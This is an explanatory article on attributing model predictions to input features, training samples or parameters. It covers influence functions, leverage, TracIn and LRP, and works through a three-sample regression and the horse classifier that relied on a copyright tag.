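# Attributing a model's prediction to input features, training samples or parameters

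## A prediction as a function of a test input and a training set

In machine learning, attribution means assigning a score to each thing that contributed to a model's prediction. These things may be parts of the input (such as the pixels of a photograph), training examples, or parts of the model itself. A loan applicant may want to know which entries on the form lowered their credit score. An engineer whose classifier confuses wolves with huskies may suspect a few mislabeled training photographs and want to find them. Separate research communities developed the methods for these purposes, and the resulting scores look similar but mean quite different things.

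### From training data to a prediction

A model is a function that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction y, such as the probability that the photograph contains a cat. The function has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which researchers write together as θ. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. Image classifiers often have millions of parameters, and language models billions.

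Training chooses the parameters. It needs a training set D, made up of training samples z₁, …, zₙ (photographs with their correct labels, for instance), and a loss L, a number that is high when the model's output for a sample is far from the correct one. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter: each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random parameter values, draws a small batch B of samples, and moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

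θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/|B|) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ), summing over the samples zᵢ in B.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The procedure then draws another batch and repeats, often many thousands of times. A training sample can affect a later prediction only through these steps. When training ends, the model keeps the parameters and no longer needs the samples.

The textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, puts this in one line: the prediction is a function of the test input and of the parameters, and the parameters are in turn a function of the training set. With one more ingredient the formula reads

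y = f(x; θ(D, s)).

Here x is the test input whose prediction we want to explain, and s is the seed, which stands for the random choices made in training, such as the initial parameter values and the order of the samples. The formula includes the seed because two training runs on identical data generally produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats θ(D) as a random variable. The formula takes the rest of the training setup (the network's architecture, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps) as given.

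Mucsányi and colleagues write that one can trace y to features of the test input (its pixels, words or table columns) or to samples in the training set. They add that one can also trace it to a single parameter θⱼ or to a layer, but warn that people can seldom make sense of individual parameters. Unlike a pixel patch or a training photograph, a weight of 0.031 in the fourth layer gives a person nothing to look at.

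### Changing the input, the training set or the parameters

The formula has three places where an experimenter can intervene.

Changing x while θ stays fixed takes the least computation. One can cover part of the photograph with a gray square, run the model again and compare the outputs. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, one color value of one pixel goes from 232 to 233 and the cat score drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. The change in output divided by the change in input approximates the slope of the score with respect to that color value, and a single backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all pixels. The choice of replacement matters, since a gray square tests what happens when a region is missing, whereas pasting a dog into the same region tests what makes the picture a cat and not a dog.

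Changing D means retraining the model. The leave-one-out effect of a training sample is the change in the prediction for x after someone deletes that sample and retrains. Measuring this effect for all n samples takes n + 1 training runs, so for large models nearly everyone estimates it instead. The experimenter also has to either hold the seed s fixed or average over many seeds. Averaging can hide changes in the spread of predictions. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one sample whose removal shifted the average prediction the most, and another whose removal shifted the average only modestly but sharply widened the spread among the retrained models. Which sample is more influential depends on how influence is defined. For systems that gather their own data as they learn, the experimenter must also choose whether to keep later data as recorded or let the altered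 learner collect new data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) attributes most disagreement among papers on such systems to different counterfactuals, and little of it to the quality of the estimates.

Changing θ directly, for example by setting one weight to zero, needs no retraining either, but it can produce parameters that no dataset would have produced. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows why with the toy model f(x) = abx, which has two parameters, a and b. Suppose training moves in infinitely small steps, an idealization called gradient flow. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. The data affect training only through g. Then a changes at the rate −gb and b at the rate −ga, so a² − b² changes at the rate −2gab + 2gab = 0 and keeps its starting value whatever the dataset. If training starts at a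 = 2 and b = 1, that value stays at 3. Setting a to zero while b is still 1 gives a² − b² = −1, a point that training could not have reached from that start on any data.

In this example, training can't produce the edited parameters, but it can produce a model that makes the same predictions. The edited model, with a = 0, always outputs zero, and so does the model with a = √3 and b = 0, which training can reach.

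Tran and colleagues prove similar conservation laws for attention layers and SwiGLU layers, both common in language models. They also prove that no such law exists for plain layers with the GELU or SiLU activation functions, so the argument doesn't apply to those layers. Real training also takes finite steps on random batches, and *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) points out that the laws then hold only approximately. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) tracked the conserved quantities in a three-layer network as it learned to recognize handwritten digits. They stayed almost constant even at fairly large step sizes, but drifted when training used momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. So an edit to θ may or may not produce parameters that training could reach. Either way, the edit tests how the trained model depends on that parameter, but doesn't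 show what the model would have become with different data.

### Why the scores are not shares of one total

Put a multiplier mᵢ in front of sample i's loss, so that mᵢ = 1 includes the sample and mᵢ = 0 drops it. For a fixed seed, and provided training responds smoothly to mᵢ, the chain rule gives the sensitivity of the prediction to that sample:

dy/dmᵢ = Σⱼ (∂f/∂θⱼ) · (dθⱼ/dmᵢ).

The term dθⱼ/dmᵢ is the response of parameter j to the sample over all of training. The term ∂f/∂θⱼ is the response of the prediction to parameter j, and is also the simplest score for that parameter. D affects y through the parameters, so every sample's score includes the parameters' sensitivities. A feature's sensitivity, ∂f/∂xₖ, holds θ constant, so it does not measure D's effect on y.

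Suppose a model with one parameter, f(x) = θx, starts at θ = 0 and trains on a single sample with input 1 and target 2. Training ends at θ = 2, so the model predicts 6 for the test input x = 3. The prediction falls to 0 if we set x to zero, delete the training sample so that θ stays at 0, or set θ to zero directly. Each intervention accounts for the entire 6, and adding them up would give 18, so it makes no sense to report that a prediction is 40% due to the input and 60% due to the data.

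### Attribution scores and three shared techniques

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats an attribution method as a function that takes a model's output for a given test input and a set of items, and returns a score for each item. The items may be features, training samples or components of the model. The scores therefore depend on the prediction, the items and a stated definition of what it means for an item to matter. Changing the items from single pixels to patches, for example, changes the scores even though the model stays the same.

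Zhang and colleagues group the best-known methods by technique and find that methods for input features, training samples and parameters all use the same few techniques. The table gives one method for each combination of technique and attribution target.

| Technique | Features of the test input | Training samples | Components of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal or replacement | Occlusion: cover a patch with gray and rerun | Leave-one-out: delete a sample and retrain | Causal tracing: disturb a run, then restore one internal signal |
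| Gradients | Input gradient: slope of the output along each pixel | Influence functions: estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining | Attribution patching: estimate the effect of swapping one internal signal |
| Fitted linear approximation | LIME: rerun with random features absent, then fit a linear model | Datamodels: retrain on many subsets, then fit a linear model | COAR: fit one score per component, so that sums of scores predict the effect of disabling several |

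Removing items one at a time is known to underrate redundant items. If the training set contains two copies of a decisive sample, deleting either copy may barely change the prediction, so both get low scores. The usual remedy is Shapley values, which average an item's effect over many subsets of the other items but take much more compute. Gradients take little compute, but they describe very small changes, and the prediction may not follow the same slope over a large change. A linear fit covers larger changes but can't represent effects that items have only in combination.

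In the component column, a component is rarely a single parameter. It may be a neuron (a hidden unit with many incoming and outgoing weights), an attention head or an entire layer. Setting a neuron's output to zero has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so it counts as a change to a group of parameters. Causal tracing puts a signal from one run into another, which changes the computation for that input but not θ.

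Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not cover everything, and some methods fit two of its categories. LIME, for example, removes features many times and fits a linear model to the results. Datamodels does the same with training samples, but its coefficients describe how a training procedure responds to its data, while LIME's describe how one trained model responds to its input.

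### Whether training samples are enough

Mucsányi and colleagues then argue in their textbook that attribution to parameters is mostly unnecessary. People who want to understand parameters end up translating them into something visible, for instance by generating an image that maximizes a class score. Since the parameters are built from the training samples, they write, "attributing to training samples is sufficient." Attribution to samples is also more useful for repairs, because an engineer who finds a bad sample can relabel it, delete it or add better ones.

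The point about repairs is a good one, but sufficiency is harder to defend because θ depends on more than D. Training on the same data with a different learning rate, network, number of steps or seed would produce different parameters. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) make the point about seeds exact by splitting the expected squared error of any forecast of a retrained model's output into two parts. One part comes from the gap between the forecast and the average output over seeds, which a better method can shrink. The other is the variance of the output around that average, which they call "unattributable" to data. No data attribution method can reduce it, because the data are the same in every run.

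The random seed can have a large effect on a prediction. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on random halves of a training set, with many seeds for each half, and divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of half. For an image classifier trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the median ratio across test images was 3.43. For two language models the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39, probably in large part because they started from pretrained parameters, while the image classifier started from scratch. Deleting one sample changes the output far less than choosing a different half of the data, so the seed's relative effect would be even larger.

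Ilyas and Engstrom get around this by fixing the seed and every other random choice, so that the parameters become a definite function of the data. They then estimate how this particular model would have turned out on different data. When they dropped random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, their estimates correlated with the true results at 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. Data attribution can therefore work for individual models, although the seed still affects the result even though the experimenter holds it constant. The textbook's derivation of influence functions instead removes the dependence on the seed by assuming a loss with a single lowest point, which every successful run would reach, but the textbook also states that deep networks usually have no such unique optimum.

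Someone who knows the data, the algorithm and the seed could rerun the training and recover θ exactly, but would still not know how the model gets from x to y. A list of influential training photographs does not show whether the network detected an ear, a texture or a caption in the corner. Zhang and colleagues describe a model whose feature scores show no reliance on sensitive attributes although some of its neurons encode a biased pattern, and conclude that a single type of attribution is insufficient. They offer this as an illustration, not an experimental result, but the reasoning also applies to training samples. Mucsányi and colleagues themselves write, in their discussion of input gradients, that the true causes of a prediction are encoded in the weights and in the formula that applies them. The sufficiency claim is best read as advice about where to look when trying to fix a dataset.

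### Checking a score and reading what it scores

Two questions apply to any attribution score. Did anyone check it by an intervention? And can a person read the thing that received it?

To check feature scores, one alters the input and reruns the model. To check parameter scores, one edits the parameters and reruns it. Either takes seconds on a small model, but checking scores for training samples requires retraining. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between a method's forecasts and the average outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. Vary and colleagues used 300 subsets of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds each, or 12,000 training runs, as the basis for their work on reducing the compute such checks need.

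Passing a check on the model also doesn't establish a cause in the world. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most feature scores, including all those based on gradients, are associations relative to a chosen reference, and become causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state. For example, raising the income on a loan form and rerunning the model is an intervention on the model's input, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the applicant got a raise, because their savings and spending would also change.

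Readability has to be tested separately, with people. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a study that measured how much feature attributions helped participants with tasks such as learning to tell similar leaves apart. An attribution method's faithfulness to the model was a poor predictor of how much it helped, and the two were negatively correlated on the leaves and on a husky-or-wolf dataset. Individual parameters are an extreme case of this mismatch between faithfulness and readability. Anyone with access to the model can set a weight to zero and measure the effect exactly, yet still not know what the weight was for. In the toy model f(x) = abx, doubling a and halving b changes no prediction, so the value of a has no meaning without the value of b.

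## A three-sample regression in which every attribution can be computed exactly

A regression with two weights and three training samples is small enough to work out every kind of attribution score with pencil and paper. It also has a single best fit, so there is no seed to hold constant. The training set is:

| Sample | x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 |

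The model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no intercept (a constant added to every prediction). Least squares fits the weights by minimizing the sum of squared errors on the training samples. No weights fit all three samples exactly, because A requires w₁ = 1, B requires w₂ = 2 and C requires w₁ + w₂ = 4. The least-squares weights are w₁ = 4/3 and w₂ = 7/3. The model then predicts 4/3 for A, 7/3 for B and 11/3 for C, so the residuals (label minus prediction) are −1/3, −1/3 and 1/3.

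For the test input x = (2, 1), the model predicts 8/3 + 7/3 = 5, where the two terms are the contributions of x₁ and x₂. Each contribution equals the effect of removing that feature, because setting x₁ to zero lowers the prediction by 8/3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 7/3. For training samples, the contribution differs from the effect of removal.

### Each sample's share of the prediction

Put the training features in a matrix X, one row per sample, and the labels in a column y. The least-squares weights are (X'X)⁻¹X'y, where the prime marks a transpose, so the prediction for x is

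x'(X'X)⁻¹X'y.

Everything to the left of y depends only on the features. In the example, X'X has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplying x' = (2, 1) by this inverse gives (1, 0). Multiplying (1, 0) by X' then takes its dot product with each sample's features, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. These are the factors on the labels:

1·1 + 0·2 + 1·4 = 5.

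For the test input (2, 1), A contributes 1 to the prediction of 5, B contributes 0 and C contributes 4. B's share depends on the test input. Changing B's label to 200 would leave the prediction for (2, 1) at 5, but for the input (0, 1) the model multiplies B's label by 2/3.

Statisticians have long written regression this way. Penn State's statistics lesson *Influential Points* calls the matrix X(X'X)⁻¹X' the hat matrix because it turns the observed labels y into the fitted values ŷ ("y-hat"). *LGB+* (2026), a paper on economic forecasting, notes that the vast majority of machine learning predictions can also be written as weighted averages of training outcomes. It uses these weights to find which past quarters contributed to a forecast of unemployment near the trough of the Great Recession.

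The prediction is only loosely an average of the training labels, because the factors in the example add up to 2, not 1, and factors can also be negative. For the input (2, 0) they are 4/3, −2/3 and 2/3, so raising B's label would lower the prediction. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) warns that negative weights are hard to interpret and can produce estimates that extrapolate beyond the data.

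### What happens when a sample is removed

With one sample removed, the two weights can fit the remaining two samples exactly. Without A, the weights become (2, 2) and the prediction rises to 6. Without B, they become (1, 3) and the prediction stays at 5. Without C, they become (1, 2) and the prediction falls to 4.

| Sample | Share | Change in prediction on removal | First-order estimate of that change |
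|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | +1/3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −1 | −1/3 |

A contributes +1 to the prediction, but removing A raises it. C contributes 4 of the predicted 5, but removing C lowers the prediction by only 1. Unlike the contributions, which add up to the prediction, the removal effects add up to zero.

A sample's share depends on how its label differs from zero, while the effect of removing it depends on how its label differs from the prediction of the model trained without it. Removal works this way because deleting a sample gives the same fit as replacing its label with that prediction. The model trained on B and C predicts 2 for A, so removing A changes the sum to 1·2 + 0·2 + 1·4 = 6. The model trained on A and B predicts 3 for C, so removing C changes the sum to 1·1 + 0·2 + 1·3 = 4. A's label of 1 is positive but lower than the 2 predicted from the other samples, so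 its share is positive and its presence lowers the prediction.

Both scores are correct. Someone auditing where the number 5 came from wants the shares, while someone deciding whether to delete a suspicious record wants the removal effects. A report that lists "the most influential training samples" is ambiguous unless it identifies the score used.

### Leverage and the first-order estimate

Nobody has to refit the model to get the exact removal effects. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, used an identity for the inverse of X'X after the deletion of one row. Applied to a single prediction, it says that removing sample i changes the prediction by

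−aᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

Here aᵢ is the sample's factor in the prediction, eᵢ is its residual and hᵢ = xᵢ'(X'X)⁻¹xᵢ is its leverage. For C, these are 1, 1/3 and 2/3, so the formula gives −(1/3)/(1/3) = −1.

Leverage measures how strongly a sample's own label affects the model's prediction for that sample. If C's label rose from 4 to 5, the model's prediction for C would rise by 2/3. Each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With three samples and two weights, the average leverage is 2/3, and by symmetry A, B and C each have a leverage of 2/3.

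The first-order estimate in the table leaves out the division by 1 − h. It comes from putting a multiplier m in front of C's squared error and taking the slope of the prediction at m = 1, as influence functions do for larger models. In this example the prediction has a simple formula for every m:

(4 + 11m) / (1 + 2m).

When C's multiplier m is 1, the prediction is 5 and its slope with respect to m is 1/3, so a straight line from there gives 4⅔ at m = 0. The true prediction at m = 0 is 4, because the curve gets steeper as m falls. Halving m lowers the prediction by only 0.25, and reducing it from there to 0 lowers the prediction by another 0.75. The first-order estimate is too small because it uses C's residual at full weight. At that weight, the fit has already moved two thirds of the way from 3, the value A and B imply, to C's label of 4, which leaves a residual of only 1/3. Without C,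 the residual is 1. Dividing the estimated change of 1/3 by 1 − h, which here means multiplying it by 3, gives the true change of 1.

The first-order estimate is even further off for the sample's own loss. Removing C raises the squared error on C from 1/9 to 1, a rise of 8/9. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives the first-order estimate for this case, 2e²h, which comes to 4/27, or a sixth of the true rise. The paper is about attacks that try to find out whether a given record was in the training set by exploiting the difference between its loss when it was included and when it was not.

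With 10,000 samples and 10 parameters, the average leverage is 0.001 and the correction hardly matters. Many modern models are closer to the three-sample case. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) explains that a sample's influence approaches a function of that sample alone when samples vastly outnumber parameters, but also depends on all the other samples when the two numbers are comparable.

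In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) measured how much this matters in practice. They trained logistic regressions, which are linear models for yes-or-no questions, on image, text and sound data, then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training samples and refitted. The ordinary first-order estimates typically understated the resulting changes. Multiplying each sample's estimate by 1/(1 − h), with h adapted to logistic regression, brought the estimates close to the refitted results. The two methods agreed when samples far outnumbered parameters or when a strong penalty kept the weights small.

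The rescaled method adds up the effects of single samples, so it can fail when the removed samples depend on each other. In the three-sample regression, the effects (+1 and −1) of removing A and C cancel, but removing both leaves only B, which provides no information about w₁.

### From leverage to influence

High leverage alone does not make a sample influential. Penn State's lesson adds an extreme point to a set of 20 samples. The point's leverage is 0.358, above the usual threshold for flagging a sample, which is 0.286 here. But the point lies near the line through the other samples, so including it changes the slope only from 5.117 to 4.927. In another version, the extreme point lies far from the line, and including it lowers the slope to 3.320.

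Cook's distance, which Cook introduced in the 1977 paper, combines a sample's residual and leverage into one number that measures how far the whole set of weights moves when the sample is deleted. Cook applied it to a well-known dataset on US employment from 1947 to 1962. The year 1951 had the largest distance, although it had neither the largest standardized residual nor the highest leverage. Cook remarks that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean conflict.

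In the three-sample regression, all three samples have a Cook's distance of 1. By this measure, removing B changes the weights as much as removing C does, but it doesn't change the prediction for (2, 1). Cook's paper also contains a version for a single prediction, which here is 1.5 for A and C and 0 for B. This version squares the change, so it loses the sign, which is needed to attribute a prediction.

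### Why the weights are a poor place to stop

Removing B from the training set leaves the prediction at 5 but changes the weights from (4/3, 7/3) to (1, 3). The contributions of x₁ and x₂ change from 8/3 and 7/3 to 2 and 3, so the feature that appears to matter more switches from x₁ to x₂.

The weights can change even when the data and every prediction stay the same. Suppose that someone records the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ and x₂. The information is identical, and least squares finds the same function in a new form:

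f(x) = 11/6 · (x₁ + x₂) − 1/2 · (x₁ − x₂).

For x = (2, 1) this is 5.5 − 0.5 = 5, so the feature contributions are now 5.5 and −0.5, and one of the weights is negative. The sample shares are still 1, 0 and 4, and the leverages and removal effects are also unchanged. Any invertible linear recombination of the features cancels out of the formula x'(X'X)⁻¹X'y, so the sample scores depend on the fitted function and the data, while the weights also depend on how the inputs are represented.

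People do read regression coefficients, of course, and often with good reason. It works under three conditions.

Interpreting the weights requires features with meaningful names. If x₁ is the number of bedrooms in a house and x₂ is the number of bathrooms, then w₁ = 4/3 means that the predicted price rises by 4/3 for each extra bedroom when the number of bathrooms is fixed. A weight on "bedrooms minus bathrooms" is harder to interpret.

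The units must be fixed because recording a length in meters instead of centimeters multiplies its weight by 100 without changing anything else. Cook's distance does not depend on units.

The features should also have little correlation with each other, since otherwise each weight depends on which other features are in the model. *Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Regression* (Chatterjee and Hadi, 1988) treats this as one of the main ways in which a fit can be sensitive. If we drop x₂ from the example and refit, w₁ rises from 4/3 to 5/2. The sum and the difference are harder to name than the original features, but their weights are more stable. Their products add up to zero over these three samples, so dropping the difference leaves the weight of the sum at 11/6.

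The weights inside a neural network usually meet none of these conditions. They multiply intermediate signals that have no names, have arbitrary scales (as in the toy model f(x) = abx), and are often correlated. So the usual interpretation of a coefficient doesn't apply to a network's weights, though the decomposition into samples still applies in a modified form.

### Adding up the training steps

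Instead of solving for the best weights, one can train the same regression by gradient descent. Start with both weights at zero, use half the sum of squared errors as the loss and take steps with a learning rate of 0.1. At the start the residuals are simply the labels, 1, 2 and 4. A step moves the weights by 0.1 times the sum of each sample's residual times its features. Its effect on the prediction for (2, 1) therefore splits by sample into

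0.1 × residual × (dot product of the sample's features with the test input).

The dot products are 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. In the first step, A adds 0.2, B adds 0.2 and C adds 1.2, so the prediction goes from 0 to 1.6. In the second step, the residuals are smaller, and A adds 0.10, B adds 0.14 and C adds 0.87. The sum of a sample's additions over all steps is its exact share of the final prediction.

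Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that the same bookkeeping works for any differentiable model if the steps are infinitely small. By the chain rule, the prediction changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt, where ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the prediction along each parameter. Under gradient flow, dθ/dt is minus the sum of the samples' loss gradients. Each of these is the loss slope L′ᵢ (how fast sample i's loss rises with the model's output for it) times ∇f(xᵢ). Integrating over training gives

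f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ₀) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) dt,

where both gradients change along the path as θ changes. In the regression ∇f(x) is just x, which is why the dot product of the features appeared above. In a network the gradient product measures whether a parameter change that raises the output for xᵢ also raises it for x. Two inputs can be far apart as pictures and still be close in this sense.

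A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with training samples through a similarity function. Domingos concludes that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, and that this makes their weights much easier to interpret. The formula is correct, but the conclusion about interpretability seems too strong. As Domingos notes, the coefficients depend on the test input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. The similarity is computed from the network's gradients at every stage of training, so the formula shows which samples moved the output, but not what the network detects in them.

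The path formula's shares also differ from those in the closed-form solution. After 100 steps, the prediction is 5.00, and the formula splits it into about −6.4 for A, −2.2 for B and 13.7 for C. After 1,000 steps, the prediction is still 5.00, but the shares are about −66.4, −32.2 and 103.7. The samples conflict, so their residuals never reach zero. At the best fit, their effects on the weights cancel and the weights stop changing, but each further step still adds to C's share and subtracts from the other two. In a model that fits its training data perfectly, the residuals would shrink to zero and the shares could settle. Otherwise, the split depends on how many more steps training runs after the weights stop changing.

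### Exact versions and TracIn

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that training with practical step sizes does not follow the idealized flow closely, and they gave a formula that holds exactly. For each step, they use the training gradients that produced it and average the test gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones.

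Later work covers optimizers used in practice. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, derive versions for random batches, momentum and Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. These versions describe the expected output over the random batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, give an exact decomposition for a single run with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The shrinking gets its own term because no training sample causes it. When the test gradient was averaged over 100 points along each step, the sum of the terms reproduced every classification of three small networks. With 10 points, it matched only 75% of the answers of the network trained on modular addition.

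Computing the shares exactly requires a lot of storage. The final parameters alone do not determine the shares, because different training sets can produce the same parameters. In the regression, two samples, (1, 0) with label 4/3 and (0, 1) with label 7/3, would give the same weights as A, B and C. To compute the sum exactly, one needs the training samples, the parameters at every step, the learning rates and a record of which samples were in each batch, or a way to replay the run. Momentum and AdamW also require the earlier gradients or running averages of them. For a network with a million parameters and 10,000 steps, the parameter states are 10 billion numbers, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Keeping a separate score for every parameter, step and sample would multiply that by the number of samples.

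TracIn, the method of Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, is a discrete approximation that needs much less. It tracks the loss on the test input instead of the prediction, so the test input needs a label. In the ideal version each step uses one sample, and a sample's score is the total fall in the test loss over the steps that used it. These scores add up exactly to the fall in test loss over the whole of training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of one sample per step unrealistic, since such training would be far too slow. The practical version uses a few checkpoints, copies of the parameters that most training runs save anyway:

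score(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z′, θₖ), summing over the checkpoints θₖ.

Here z is the training sample, z′ is the test input with its label, and ηₖ is the learning rate around that checkpoint. The calculation requires storing only the checkpoints, the learning rates and the training set.

Garima and colleagues checked the approximations on a small network for handwritten digits. The gradient products for single steps correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes in test loss. The choice of checkpoints mattered more, because the loss is flat late in training and the gradients carry little information. A single checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. The team also deliberately mislabeled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by each one's influence score on itself. The first fifth of the ranking contained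 more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for influence functions and another earlier method.

Garima and colleagues argue that TracIn handles duplicates better than removal does. The steps that used either copy of a decisive sample lowered the test loss, so both copies get credit. This is useful for explaining how training went, but not for predicting what a different training set would have produced. Eichin and colleagues tested their scores on that prediction task with two small image datasets. No method did well, but their scores did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, which was built for the task.

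## The horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag

In the three-sample regression, a feature's contribution to the prediction equaled the effect of setting that feature to zero, because the model is linear. Image classifiers are not linear, and the many methods researchers have proposed for scoring an image's pixels often disagree. In the best-known success of these methods, researchers used them to discover that a classifier recognized horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

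*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported the tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), by largely the same team, studied the case in more detail. The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 images labeled for 20 kinds of object. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, not a deep network. It describes many small patches of a grayscale image, compares them with 256 typical patterns and summarizes the comparison in one long list of numbers. A separate linear classifier for each kind of object turns the list into a score. The list has separate entries for eight areas of the image, including strips and quarters, so the classifier can give extra weight to something that always appears near the bottom.

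Both teams compared this model with a deep network trained first on the much larger ImageNet collection and then on PASCAL VOC. They used average precision, a standard measure of how well a model ranks images that contain the object above the rest. On sheep, the Fisher vector model scored 49.6% and the network 74.0%. On horses they nearly tied, at 80.5% and 81.6%, so the horse result did not suggest a problem.

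In the heat maps, which color each pixel by its score, the deep network's high scores lay on the horse and rider. Almost all of the Fisher vector model's score lay in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a small copyright tag. An average over many horse pictures showed the same corner. The team found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse images, in both the training set and the test set, so a model that had learned the tag also did well on the test. Lapuschkin and colleagues call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that supposedly did arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

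### Removing the tag and pasting it onto a car

The heat map suggested that the tag mattered, so the researchers tested this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they placed a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector model correctly detected no horse, but it detected one after they pasted in the tag.

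These demonstrations on individual pictures show that the tag could decide a prediction, but not how often it did. Four fifths of the horse images had no tag, so the model must have used other cues as well. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heat maps for the horse images. They found four groups, in which the high scores lay on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, on a tag in an upright picture, or on a tag in a wide picture.

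### Several ways to score a feature

A toy horse detector with two features is enough to compare the main methods. Let h measure how horse-like the middle of the picture is, and t how tag-like the corner is, with neither below zero. The detector's score is the larger of the two. A small network can compute it as

f(h, t) = ReLU(h) + ReLU(t − h),

where ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Take a picture with a barely visible horse and a clear tag, so that h = 1 and t = 3. The two neurons output 1 and 2, and the score is 3.

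The **gradient** method scores feature j by the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ. Here the score is 0 for h and 1 for t, because the tag t is larger than h and a slight change in h doesn't change f.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ, which gives 0 for h and 3 for t. In a linear model without an intercept, these products equal the contributions from the regression.

**Integrated gradients.** A slope at one point can be misleading when the output levels off. If the score were t up to a maximum of 1, then at t = 3 the slope would be zero, although the tag would be responsible for the whole score. Integrated gradients avoid this by moving in a straight line from a baseline x̄, an input that stands for "nothing there," to the actual input x, and averaging the slopes along the way:

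(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x̄ + a(x − x̄)) da.

In the capped example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the tag gets 3 · ⅓ = 1, the full score. In the toy detector, with both features at 0 in the baseline, the result is again 0 for h and 3 for t.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** This is the method behind the horse heat maps. It starts with the output and passes it back through the model, layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

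Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ.

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the value of input i times its weight. In the toy detector, the neuron ReLU(h) has relevance 1 and passes it all to h. The neuron ReLU(t − h) has relevance 2 and passes 3 to t and −1 to h, which are the amounts they contributed. The totals are 0 for h and 3 for t. A popular variant counts only positive contributions, so t receives all the relevance from the second neuron, and the totals become 1 for h and 2 for t.

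For the Fisher vector model, Bach and colleagues added a constant to the denominator, because contributions of opposite sign can nearly cancel and make the fractions very large. The constant absorbs some of the relevance, so the scores no longer add up exactly to the output. Bach and colleagues also spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which is why the horse heat maps look coarse.

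**Shapley values.** Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all orders of arrival. For p features this gives

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

summing over all sets S of other features, where v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. In the toy detector, if h arrives first it adds 1 and t then adds 2. If t arrives first it adds 3 and h adds nothing. The averages are ½ for h and 2½ for t. The number of sets doubles with every feature, so for images, software such as the popular SHAP package estimates the values by blocking out groups of pixels.

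| Method | h (horse) | t (tag) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting one feature to zero | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 3 | 3 |
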